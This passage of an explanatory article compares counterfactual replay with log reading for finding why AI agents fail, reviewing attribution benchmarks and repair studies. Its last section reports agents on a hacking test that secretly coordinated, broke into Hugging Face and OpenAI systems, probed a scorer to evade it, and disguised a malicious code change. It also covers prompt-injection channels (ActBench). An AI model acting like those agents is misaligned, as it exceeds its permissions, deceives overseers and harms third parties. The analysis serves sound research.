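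The tests covered 37 groups of runs with about 164,000 events. Cha and colleagues counted how many of the five events that replay ranked most influential were also in the predictor's top five. In groups not seen in training, the predictor found 93% of them, compared with 73% for a simple weighted sum of the same features. A method that replayed candidate events found 91%, using an average of 11.8 replays per run. But five events picked at random included 45% of the right ones, which suggests that most runs had few candidates. Picking the right five steps out of 50 would be much harder.

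The decision trees helped most where the important event had few connections to others. In one group of runs where agents wrote and tested code, the trees found all of the most influential events and the weighted sum found none, because those events were tool calls at the outer edge of the graph.

Most of the runs were adapted from datasets for question answering, arithmetic and similar tasks, and the replays were deterministic, unlike those of a live agent. The predictor also learned only what happens when an event is removed. Removing the search result at step 4 of the refund would leave the agent without any policy, so the step would look influential whether the policy was old or current.

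Cha and colleagues also trained a version on the human labels in Who&When. It picked the marked step in 37% of the automatically generated runs and 24% of the longer, hand-built ones, compared with 14% and 5% for random guessing. Such a predictor is too unreliable to show where a run went wrong, but an investigator can use it to choose which steps to test first. Testing the five highest-ranked steps takes 100 continuations instead of 1,000, and if none of them shows a loss, the investigator can still bisect the whole run.

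## Does replay find causes that reading the log misses?

The shop could also try to explain the wrong refund without reruns, by having somebody read the finished log and name the step that went wrong. Many published explanations of agent failures come from such readings, by people or language models. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, points out that an ordinary program throws an error at the point of failure, while an agent can fail without throwing one.

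Every step in the refund log looks sensible. The agent searched for the policy, read it and applied it correctly. Only a reader who knows that the rules changed in the spring will suspect step 4, and even that reader can't tell from the log whether the agent would have paid €204 with the current policy.

### An imagined replay

In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* turned log reading into a task with a score. Its authors call manual inspection slow and error-prone, and propose that language models do it instead. Their test set, Who&When, has 126 failed runs from automatically generated multi-agent systems and 58 from hand-built ones. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. If Z is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the decisive step is

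t* = the smallest t for which Z(run with aₜ corrected and every later step run again) = 1

This definition describes a replay, but the people who apply it usually imagine the replay instead of running it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers 486 runs by customer-service and coding agents. Without executing any change, its annotators read the task, the log and the outcome, and chose the earliest step that caused the failure. They also saw suggestions from language models, which may have biased the labels towards mistakes that models already notice. Automated methods do much the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step by its effect on the outcome but has a model estimate that effect by reasoning over the log.

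People can recognise a mistake in a log fairly reliably. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection in which annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, with 89.1% agreement. Deciding which mistake mattered is harder, since many failed runs contain several. Ma and colleagues, for instance, doubted about half of the Who&When labels they reviewed. Some mistakes may not matter. MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from agent logs, includes failures to verify results, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such failures are also frequent in successful runs.

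### Scores since 2025

The best method in the original Who&When experiments identified the marked step in about 25% of the automatically generated runs and 9% of the hand-built ones. Scores have since risen a good deal. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) pass each log through a language model and train a small network to score each step from the model's internal activations. They compare this with language models that simply read the log, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

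| Test set | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated (124 runs) | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built (58 runs) | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| AFTraj (163 runs) | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro, text (1,251 runs) | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

Scores depend heavily on how the model reads the log. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 19.0% on AFTraj and 33.3% on Who&When Pro when it received the whole log at once.

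The high scores in the lower half of the table come from two sets in which experimenters planted all or most of the errors. For these sets, ReCast also learned from other runs of the same benchmark, while for Who&When it learned from a separate collection. Two audits from October 2026 give reasons to doubt that a high score on such a set means a method can find causes.

### Always naming the last step

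Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare log readers with rules that never read the log, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. They give a method credit only for its lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best blind rule

Their own test set uses customer-service agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders, and success is judged by the final state of the database. On three groups of failed runs by Llama models, a rule that always names the last step as the cause was right in 67% of 39 runs, 88% of 34 and 96% of 110. GPT-4o, reading the logs, was less accurate than this rule on every group.

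The rule does so well because of how the labels are made. Naagarajan and Streif repeat the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the database and check whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first database change after which the correct actions no longer could. Usually there is no such change, because the agent stops or hands the customer to a human while the task can still be completed. By convention, the label then goes to the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger collection of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. These were 56 of the 154 airline failures and 10 of the 442 shop failures.

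Naagarajan and Streif then kept only 38 failures with a confirmed step. On these, the best blind rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. The rule's earlier success therefore came from the labels on runs in which the agent gave up. The 38 runs can't show much more than that, because they are so short that a random guess is often right.

GPT-4o's poor results are also partly due to the labeling convention. In the 32 longer runs of one airline group, it named one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the late label only six times. Another model, Mistral Small, improved from 41% to 85% on one group and from 5% to 31% on another when its prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step. If an early step made the agent give up, naming that step is more useful to the shop than naming the step where the agent gave up.

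A confirmed label marks the step at which the damage became final, which may come after the step that caused it. In the refund run, this check would probably pick the payment at step 9, which only carried out a decision that the old policy had already settled. The check can also miss causes in runs where the agent gave up. Suppose a lookup fails at step 3 and the agent hands the customer to a human. Replacing the error and continuing the run could show that the failed lookup was the cause, even though no change to the database ever put the goal out of reach. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of how many failures have a cause that replay can find.

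The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step also depends on the agent, the task and the exact test. For agents built on GPT-4.1 in a newer version of the benchmark, Naagarajan and Streif confirmed a decisive step in 63% of 60 shop failures and 87% of 199 telecom failures. For a coding agent, they confirmed a decisive step in 8% of 198 failures when the developers' fix had to make the tests pass, but in 52% when the fix only had to apply to the agent's code.

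Blind rules do much worse on Who&When, where the marked steps are spread through the run. But always naming the last step still finds 12.1% of the marked steps in the hand-built runs, more than the best method in the original Who&When experiments. Always naming the second step finds 26% in the automatically generated runs, about as many as the best method there. Later methods do better, and six of ten published results on Who&When beat the best of the first, middle and last rules by more than chance would explain. The strongest, a log-reading method called RAFFLES, found 51.6% of the marked steps in the automatically generated runs, against 15.9% for always naming the first step.

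### Labels made by replay

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also executes the replay that the definition describes, using two methods on runs from six multi-agent systems. For a failed run, a language model sees the log, the error messages and the correct solution. It proposes a corrected action for each step in turn, starting with the first, and the system reruns all later steps after each correction. The first step whose correction makes the run succeed is labelled as the cause. For a successful run, the experimenters corrupt the action at a randomly chosen step and rerun the rest. If the run now fails, they label the corrupted step as the cause. Together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which Zhang and colleagues used to train a model that reads logs.

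Both methods decide each label from a single continuation, and the published procedure has no placebo rerun. In the refund example, with both policies in the shop's folder, a run continued from any step before the search fails only about 30% of the time. The model might "correct" the harmless first step by rewording it, and the continuation would then succeed 70% of the time. The chance that one of the first three steps gets the label, although none of them mattered, is 1 − 0.305³ = 97%.

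The same problem affects the corrupted runs. In tests by Luan and colleagues, more than half of the unchanged reruns of successful runs failed. Those reruns started from the beginning, so runs continued from a later step should vary less. But in a system that unstable, a harmless change will often seem to have caused a failure.

The model that proposes corrections also has the answer. Zhang and colleagues ask it for a minimal correction that doesn't reveal the complete solution, but a correction at step 1 could still steer the agent towards the current policy. Step 1 would then get the label even if nothing had gone wrong by that point, because the label goes to the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed.

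*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It replays the opening steps of a successful run exactly, injects one failure and lets the agent continue. Its 12,326 failed runs come from 26 benchmarks and cover text, images and video. In the refund example, the experimenters would take a run that correctly paid €204, replay steps 1 to 4 and make the agent overlook the deduction at step 5. Step 5 would then be the label, so nobody would have to judge from the log which step caused the failure.

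Who&When Pro replays the opening steps of a run to avoid drift. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the paper criticizes AgenTracer for regenerating the whole run, because the steps before the injected error can also change and a second mistake could enter before the labelled one. However, Zhang and colleagues describe AgenTracer as rerunning only the later steps, and the criticism includes no measured rate of drift, so it is hard to say how many labels are affected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no replay certificate for Who&When Pro's own replays.

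### Traces of the injected error

Replaying the opening of a run exactly doesn't make the injected error look like a natural one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a program could find the injected step without comparing it with the rest of the run, as finding an error normally requires. In one run of a text game, for example, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book.

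Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. They used the two text systems in Who&When Pro whose logs include the agent's reasoning. From the reasoning alone, the classifier found the injected step in all 311 runs of the text-game agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found 58.8% of the injected steps in the text game.

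The text-game runs contain a second clue to where the error is. Who&When Pro injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and in this system the later steps contain no reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the error is at the last step that contains reasoning.

Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the text-game labels, and these scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the two models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. The small models had learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, which would not help in a real log.

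Nobody has run this test on ReCast, which also learned from Who&When Pro labels, so it may or may not rely on the same traces. Until someone does, its 91.4% doesn't show that it finds causes. The classifier may also have succeeded because some injected steps state their mistakes so plainly that a careful reader could spot them in the step itself, a possibility Xu and Gao acknowledge.

The AFTraj set allows a direct comparison, because 108 of its 163 failures have injected errors and 55 arose naturally:

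| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained classifier on a model's internal activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the mix of errors in the set. GPT-4.1 is far ahead on natural errors, which are the ones the shop cares about. ReCast found about 137 of the same failures (84.1%). Even if those include every injected error, they also include at least 29 of the 55 natural ones, so ReCast can't depend on traces of injection alone.

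The type of task explains part of the gap, since every coding failure in the set is injected. In a separate test on 468 failures from non-coding tasks, Xu and Gao compared the word classifier with one that used only the position, length and form of each turn. The words raised accuracy on injected errors from 44.6% to 64.2%, but accuracy on natural errors was lower with the words (58.1%) than without them (63.1%). So injected errors seem to leave traces in the wording even when the type of task is the same.

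The measure of success can also mislead. In a third benchmark, Aegis, a reader must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. A rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But the rule named exactly the right agents in 1.5% of 600 conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Reading many logs together raises a different problem, because a pattern among the failures may only reflect which runs somebody chose to collect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that test whether agents can be attacked. In these runs, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a channel such as a local file or a reply from an online service, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know which channel most often leads to unsafe actions.

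The instruction arrived in a service's reply in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs in which the attack succeeded, and in 84.6% (225 of 266) of the benchmark's task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label. The successful attacks therefore had almost the same mix of channels as the benchmark itself, so the 84.9% figure is not strong evidence that service replies are the most dangerous channel.

After adjusting for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for service replies compared with local files. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are consistent with lower odds as well as doubled odds. The logs were also biased, because the point at which the agent first met the instruction could be recovered in about 97% of the runs with service replies but only 69% of the others. They conclude that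 these data can't show an effect of the channel in either direction.

The shop could make the same mistake by blaming document searches because 85% of its wrong refunds involved one. If 85% of all its refunds involve a search, that figure doesn't show that searches cause errors. Comparing failed refunds with successful ones would correct this, but difficult cases may need more searches and also fail more often. A replay avoids both problems because it continues the same run with and without the suspected document. The equivalent test for ActBench would continue from the same state twice, with the same instruction placed once in a service reply and once in a local file.

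### What log reading is good for

Reading a log takes one model call, or one call per step, while the search by Shen and colleagues needed about 276 continuations for each failed run. Log reading also needs no environment, so it works on old runs that nobody can rebuild. With thousands of logs, it may be the only practical way to find recurring behaviors. The survey cites a study of 120 runs that found agents repeating the same action or ignoring tool outputs. Such behaviors are worth knowing about even before anyone has shown that they cause failures.

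Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx, its tool for diagnosing failed runs, is 23.6 percentage points more accurate than simple prompting at locating failures. AgentRx also records the reasons for its diagnosis, which makes it easier for an investigator to check the diagnosis against the run.

Most importantly, reading the log helps people decide what to change. Placebo reruns from several points can show that the refund run went wrong at step 4, but not that the date of the document was the problem. Somebody has to read the search result and think of replacing it. A shortlist of suspect steps is often enough to guide that reading. On 85 runs from a third collection of multi-agent failures, ReCast ranked the marked step first in only 35.7% of runs, but among its top five in 78%.

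This evidence doesn't settle whether replay finds causes that good log readers miss. The audits show that scores on several benchmarks overstate how well methods find causes, but they don't measure how often a careful reader of a real log is wrong. To measure that, experimenters have to run repairs at the steps that readers name, as ReplayRCA does when it compares labels with repairs. Ma and colleagues came close to this when they replayed trials with model-written corrections, most of which did not make the trial succeed.

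Running the whole task repeatedly is a compromise between reading the log and replay. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes FAMAS, which repeatedly reruns a failed task and ranks actions by statistics across the runs. In the refund example, the old policy would appear in most failed runs and few successful ones, so the search that returned it would rank high. But any later step that the old policy makes more likely, such as writing "full refund" in a note, would rank just as high. The shop would still have to change one of these steps and continue the run to learn which was the cause.

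## How often does a single change avert the failure?

An investigator who suspects that a step caused a failure can change the step, let the agent continue, and count how often it succeeds. Four research groups have done this on collections of failed runs, with success rates from 17.6% to 55.8%. Only one group subtracted the successes the agent would have had without the change.

### Advice at a suspicious step

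Luan and colleagues gave the same 200 web tasks to three frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. One task asks which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. The 536 runs that failed make up their SymFail dataset.

The SymTrace experiments first measured how often a failure returns when nobody changes anything. Human annotators had marked the step at which each run went wrong. SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that step and let the agents continue from there. The agents failed in the same way in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. The gap was larger when replay reused more of the original run, rising from about 10 percentage points with two or three reused events to about 26 with nine or more.

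Some replays still differed because the agents made different choices after the branch point or because the web had changed. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run and refused it in the replay.

The repair test uses fixed rules, not the annotators' marks, to check each finished step for symptoms, such as repeating an action without new information or answering a question that needs a search before any search has succeeded. A language model then confirms or rejects each finding. Neither the rules nor the model has access to the correct answer. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace rebuilds the run and adds a message that names the symptom, gives the evidence and asks the agent to reconsider.

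| What the agents received | Attempts per run | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A message about the symptom, at the suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| A complete rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| A complete rerun with a request to reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| A complete rerun with general criticism of the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| A general message at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
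| A general message at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The message about the symptom repaired 94 runs that the unguided reruns did not, and the reruns repaired 23 that the message did not, so the message's advantage is unlikely to be chance. However, the suspicious step got a specific message while the random and last steps got only a general one, and Luan and colleagues say they can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the advice. The suspicion score hardly predicted success. The message repaired 24.36% of the 78 runs with the highest scores, compared with 20.15% overall.

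They also did no placebo reruns from the suspicious steps. The reproduction test gives a rough upper limit, since at most 19.22% of the unchanged replays from the annotators' steps can have succeeded. The true figure is probably much lower, because even three complete reruns rescued few runs.

The results for the complete reruns may be too low, however. The unguided method must have started at least 1,534 attempts, because 499 runs failed all three times and 37 others needed at least one attempt each. Yet Luan and colleagues recorded only 1,021 model calls. Either the count missed some calls, or many attempts ended without making any, perhaps because of an error, and were counted as failed repairs.

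### One replacement action against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is the study closest to the refund example. It uses a simulated online shop, built for the study, in which agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. In the late-delivery tasks, the shop's documents include an outdated policy alongside the current one. A program checks the final state of the shop, including whether refunds are correct to the cent, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

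Four small models attempted the tasks. To select failures that recur, the experimenters counted a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They then replayed each failed run five times, without changes, from just before the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. They kept the runs in which at most one of the five replays succeeded, which left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

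Thirteen models then tried to repair these failures. The experimenters gave each model the whole log and told it that the run had failed, but not why. The model had to name one step and a replacement for the action at that step. The experimenters rebuilt the run up to that step by repeating every recorded action, and checked that each result matched the log byte for byte. They removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that the model could not send the agent instructions. They then carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue five times.

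For the placebo, they repeated the agent's original action at the same step and ran another five continuations. Their score, causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Its score is the 55.8% of continuations that succeeded after its replacements, minus 4.5 points for the placebo. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

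Other results make the ranking unreliable. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer, enough to move it from last place to fourth. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them, and its scores for individual failures differed by 21 points on average. A shop using a model to explain a wrong refund should therefore ask it more than once.

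### What the placebo removes

To measure how often the agent succeeds without any diagnosis, Canale and Soulis picked a random step in each run and repeated the agent's own action there. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations.

The agent's chance of recovery also depended on where the replay started. At the steps the 13 models chose, the placebo succeeded between 0% and 19% of the time, depending on how far into the run they were. When the replay started just before the first irreversible action, the rate was 3.5%, but this is probably too low because it comes from the replays used to select the failures.

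The placebo is also limited because it repeats the agent's original action, even if that action was the mistake. In the refund run, paying €204 at step 9 would be compared with paying €240 again, which can't succeed unless the shop can recover the money. The score would then be high even if the agent would usually have paid €204 on another try. An investigator should add a second control that redraws the action at the same step, to measure how often the agent would choose the right action on its own.

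### Failures that no single action repaired

The result depended more on the failure than on the model. Averaged over the 13 models, the score was below 20 points for 35% of the failures and above 80 for 19% of them. The models gained an average of 73.5 points when the agent had left out both a refund and an email, but only 13.4 when the final state contained three or more kinds of error.

Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Even if an investigator could pick the most successful of the 13 replacements for each failure, only 72.3% of continuations would succeed. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct.

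Another experiment tested whether a model could do well by always changing the last step, since blind rules like this scored well on several log-reading tests. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, because the agent had usually left out one action at the end.

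These results apply to recurring failures by small agents that ran without extended reasoning. The experimenters also tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which was much better at the tasks, but found only three that recurred in fresh attempts. None of the three qualified, because the agent recovered from them in 60% to 80% of unchanged replays. A stronger agent's failures may therefore be mostly due to chance, in which case a single change would add little to an unchanged replay.

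### Reading what the agent had skipped

A replacement action can either redo the faulty operation, such as issuing a refund for the correct sum, or make the agent read something it had skipped. Replacements that redid the operation gained 46.5 points, and those that made the agent read something gained 41.1. The difference is hard to interpret because models chose the two kinds of replacement for different failures.

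The reading replacements are the closest test so far of the policy change in the refund run. The model can only call a real tool, not write the observation, and the agent must then decide what to do with the result. If the agent succeeds more often than after the placebo, this is good evidence that the failure depended on the missing information.

Some tasks put part of the information in images, such as a delivery slip with a handwritten date. In 17 of the 33 failures on such tasks, the agent had never opened an image. The models gained 50.2 points on these 17 failures and 27.6 on the other 16, where the agent had opened an image and still failed. Two of the 13 models could not read images, yet they gained 42.4 and 39.4 points on the image tasks. They could still detect from the log that the agent hadn't opened the image, and opening it was often enough to avert the failure.

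### Thirteen diagnoses of one run

In one failure that Canale and Soulis describe, a customer had asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued the refunds, sent an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

| Step and replacement | Models | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
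| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 3 of 5 for two models, 1 of 5 for one | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The checker had found no fault with the refunds, so the €2.66 must have been correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced it with a wrong refund that the agent could not undo, and a run that had often recovered now always failed.

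The placebo at step 43 resends the faulty email, and the agent recovered in one of five attempts. The placebo at step 42 repeats the correct refund and then lets the agent write a new email, and the agent succeeded in three of five attempts. The failure therefore probably depended in part on how the agent worded the email. Measured against the step 42 placebo, a better email at step 43 would gain about 40 percentage points instead of 80.

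The gain from looking up an order at step 34 may be due to chance. If the replacement made no difference, a gap as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur about one time in six. This noise matters much less in an average over 62 failures.

### Repairing a run before it fails

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors, which lack the hindsight of a model reading a finished log. The supervisor saw the run up to each irreversible action and could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could replace only one action per run. It did not know whether the run would fail. The experimenters mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs and subtracted 5 points for every intervention.

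Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with a net gain of 29.1 points per run, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, at 27.5. The supervisors intervened in almost all of the failing runs. They also intervened in one to eight of the 25 successful runs, but this did almost no harm because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also the agent in 41 of the 62 failures. The agent ran without extended reasoning, while the supervisor used the maximum. Some of those failures might therefore be prevented without a supervisor if the agent reasoned before each irreversible action.

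Of the four models that took both tests, three did about as well live as with hindsight. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gained 45.2 points on the failing runs when it read the finished log but only 30.6 when it supervised them live. When supervising, it made the agent read something in 81% of its interventions, compared with 41% to 48% for the others, and it often intervened earlier than the step it later named from the finished log. An agent sent to read the policy early can still make the same mistake later. GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore understand a failure well once it knows about it but be poor at choosing when to intervene.

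### Repairs without a placebo

In the DoVer experiments, Ma and colleagues corrected one instruction or plan in each trial of a failed run, then continued the run three times from each correction. Of these continuations, 17.6% succeeded on the two harder sets of tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% in a system of agents that solve school maths problems.

None of these figures is compared with the success rate of unchanged replays. This matters most for the maths problems, because the agents had solved 91% of the 2,400 on the first attempt. Many of the remaining failures may have been bad luck, and an unchanged replay might have solved a good share of them.

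Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that act only after the agents give their final answer. One asks a model to criticise and rewrite the answer, and the other passes the criticism to the agents and gives them one more round. Neither fixed any of 26 failed runs. The comparison shows that a correction at the end of a long run came too late, but not how many of DoVer's successes would have happened without any correction.

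An unsuccessful correction can count against the diagnosis. In one run, the model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The agent followed the instruction to open the file, and the run failed again. More often, the result was unclear because the agents didn't carry out the instruction or because too few of the three continuations agreed. Between 29% and 67% of the corrections were inconclusive in this way on the three sets of web tasks.

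REFLECT compares its corrective message with a placebo message and with a message at the wrong step. Neither control measures how often the agent recovers without any message.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overall repair rate of the studies without a placebo, at 42.7% (555 of 1,299 failed runs). For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three small corrections. A step counts as responsible if at least one of the three leads to success, and a run counts as repaired if it has at least one responsible step. With this many attempts, a run can easily count as repaired by chance. If a run has ten steps and a pointless correction leads to success 5% of the time, at least one of the 30 corrections will succeed in 79% of runs.

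The prompt that asks for corrections also raises the rate on some tasks, because it includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on a set of difficult search questions and from 64.7% to 58.7% on medical search questions. The share hardly changed on maths problems and rose on programming tasks.

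Only the programming tasks were fully replayed, with the corrected program run against its tests. On the other three sets, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. A manual check confirmed 86.2% of 29 graded repairs of medical search runs, which would lower the repair rate there from 44.5% to 38.4%. On the programming tasks, rewriting the whole answer after self-criticism repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

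### Why the rates are not comparable

| Study | Failures | Change | Chances to succeed | Success rate | Control for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | All 536 failed web runs | Advice at a suspicious step | One continuation per run | 20.15% | Another message at other steps |
| Canale and Soulis | 62 failures chosen because they recur | One replacement action | Five continuations, averaged | 55.8% for the best model, 51.3 points above the placebo | The original action at the same step |
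| Ma and colleagues | Failed trials on four sets of tasks | A corrected instruction or plan | Three continuations per trial, averaged | 17.6% to 49.0% | None |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | 1,299 failures on four sets of tasks | A rewritten step | Three corrections for each step, best one counts | 42.7% | None |

The choice of failures can raise or lower the rates. Requiring that failures recur lowers them by excluding runs that are easy to rescue. Canale and Soulis also exclude runs in which the agent ran out of steps, which raises the rates because changing one action is unlikely to save such runs.

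DoVer's 17.6% also uses a different unit. It is a rate per continuation of a trial, and the harder sets had three to four trials per run. If a run had four trials and each correction had an independent 17.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 54% of the time. Trials of the same run are not independent, so the real share of runs with at least one rescue is probably lower than 54%, but it must still exceed the rate per trial in most cases.

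The same success rate would mean different things in different settings, because the agents' chances of succeeding by luck differ. In the simulated shop, continuing from a random step without any change succeeded 27.7% of the time. Targeted advice succeeded 20.15% of the time on SymFail, but the web agents there had a much smaller chance of succeeding by luck.

### A successful repair may miss the cause

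In the refund run, changing step 9 to pay €204 would score about as well against a placebo as changing step 4 to search for the current policy. However, the change at step 9 would not stop the agent from overpaying the next customer with a late return.

Canale and Soulis give almost the same example and say that their score treats both answers as correct. They consider this the right standard for an operator who wants to know whether a correction works. This also explains why how often a model chooses the same step as most other models is a poor measure of repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, in 87% of the failures, but came eighth in causal repair.

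Ma and colleagues likewise found that several changes could each repair the same run, so a successful repair does not show that the changed step was where the run first went wrong.

Repairing one step can fix a run even when the cause of the failure lies outside it. CausalFlow requires agents to record their work in a fixed format with labelled steps. On 1,319 school maths problems, the model solved 1,162 when it answered freely and only 989 when it used the format. CausalFlow then repaired 173 of the failures, which brought the total back to 1,162. It traced each of these failures to a particular faulty step, but dropping the format would probably have prevented many of them.

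A failed repair also doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause, because the agent may have lacked the means to carry out the correction. DoVer's corrections failed in three cases, then solved all three after Ma and colleagues gave the browsing agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improved how it read PDF files.

To study causes, Canale and Soulis recommend adding labels that mark where a failure originated. Another replay would be more useful to the shop than such labels, given the doubts about those in Who&When. It would replace only the old policy file and let the agent do its own searches and calculations.

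## Can the method be applied to a real incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Counterfactual replay could help answer questions about the incident, such as whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable. The incident left a very large record, but the outside investigators worked by reading logs.

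METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a program by using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

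Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents soon found another way to work out their flags, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using it. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the flag would have been enough to pass.

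### Six days with the logs

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work in its offices for six days. It had planned for two days but invited them back twice. According to The Indian Express, they could study the logs only there.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, with the agents' full reasoning. METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285. OpenAI then searched that set for the agents that had written some 300 messages clearly about the attack, but found only 25% of them. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them.

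OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. METR could not examine the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which happened after July 13. It also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things under different circumstances, which is the kind of question replay is meant to answer.

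Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

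### What the investigators tested

METR's report describes no test in which a model continued from a logged point, with or without a change. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the report calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). METR could not query it because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could access but describes using only for analysis.

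The report's experiments test the record of the incident. METR had Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, checked how complete the transcripts were, and reconstructed the times of the agents' actions. Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack, which METR used for some technical details. A timeline only shows events in order, so it can't be used to test whether changing one event would have changed what followed.

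METR's explanation of why agents joined the attack relies largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Sol labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Even if they are all correct, an agent that gave three reasons might have joined for any one of them, or might have joined without them.

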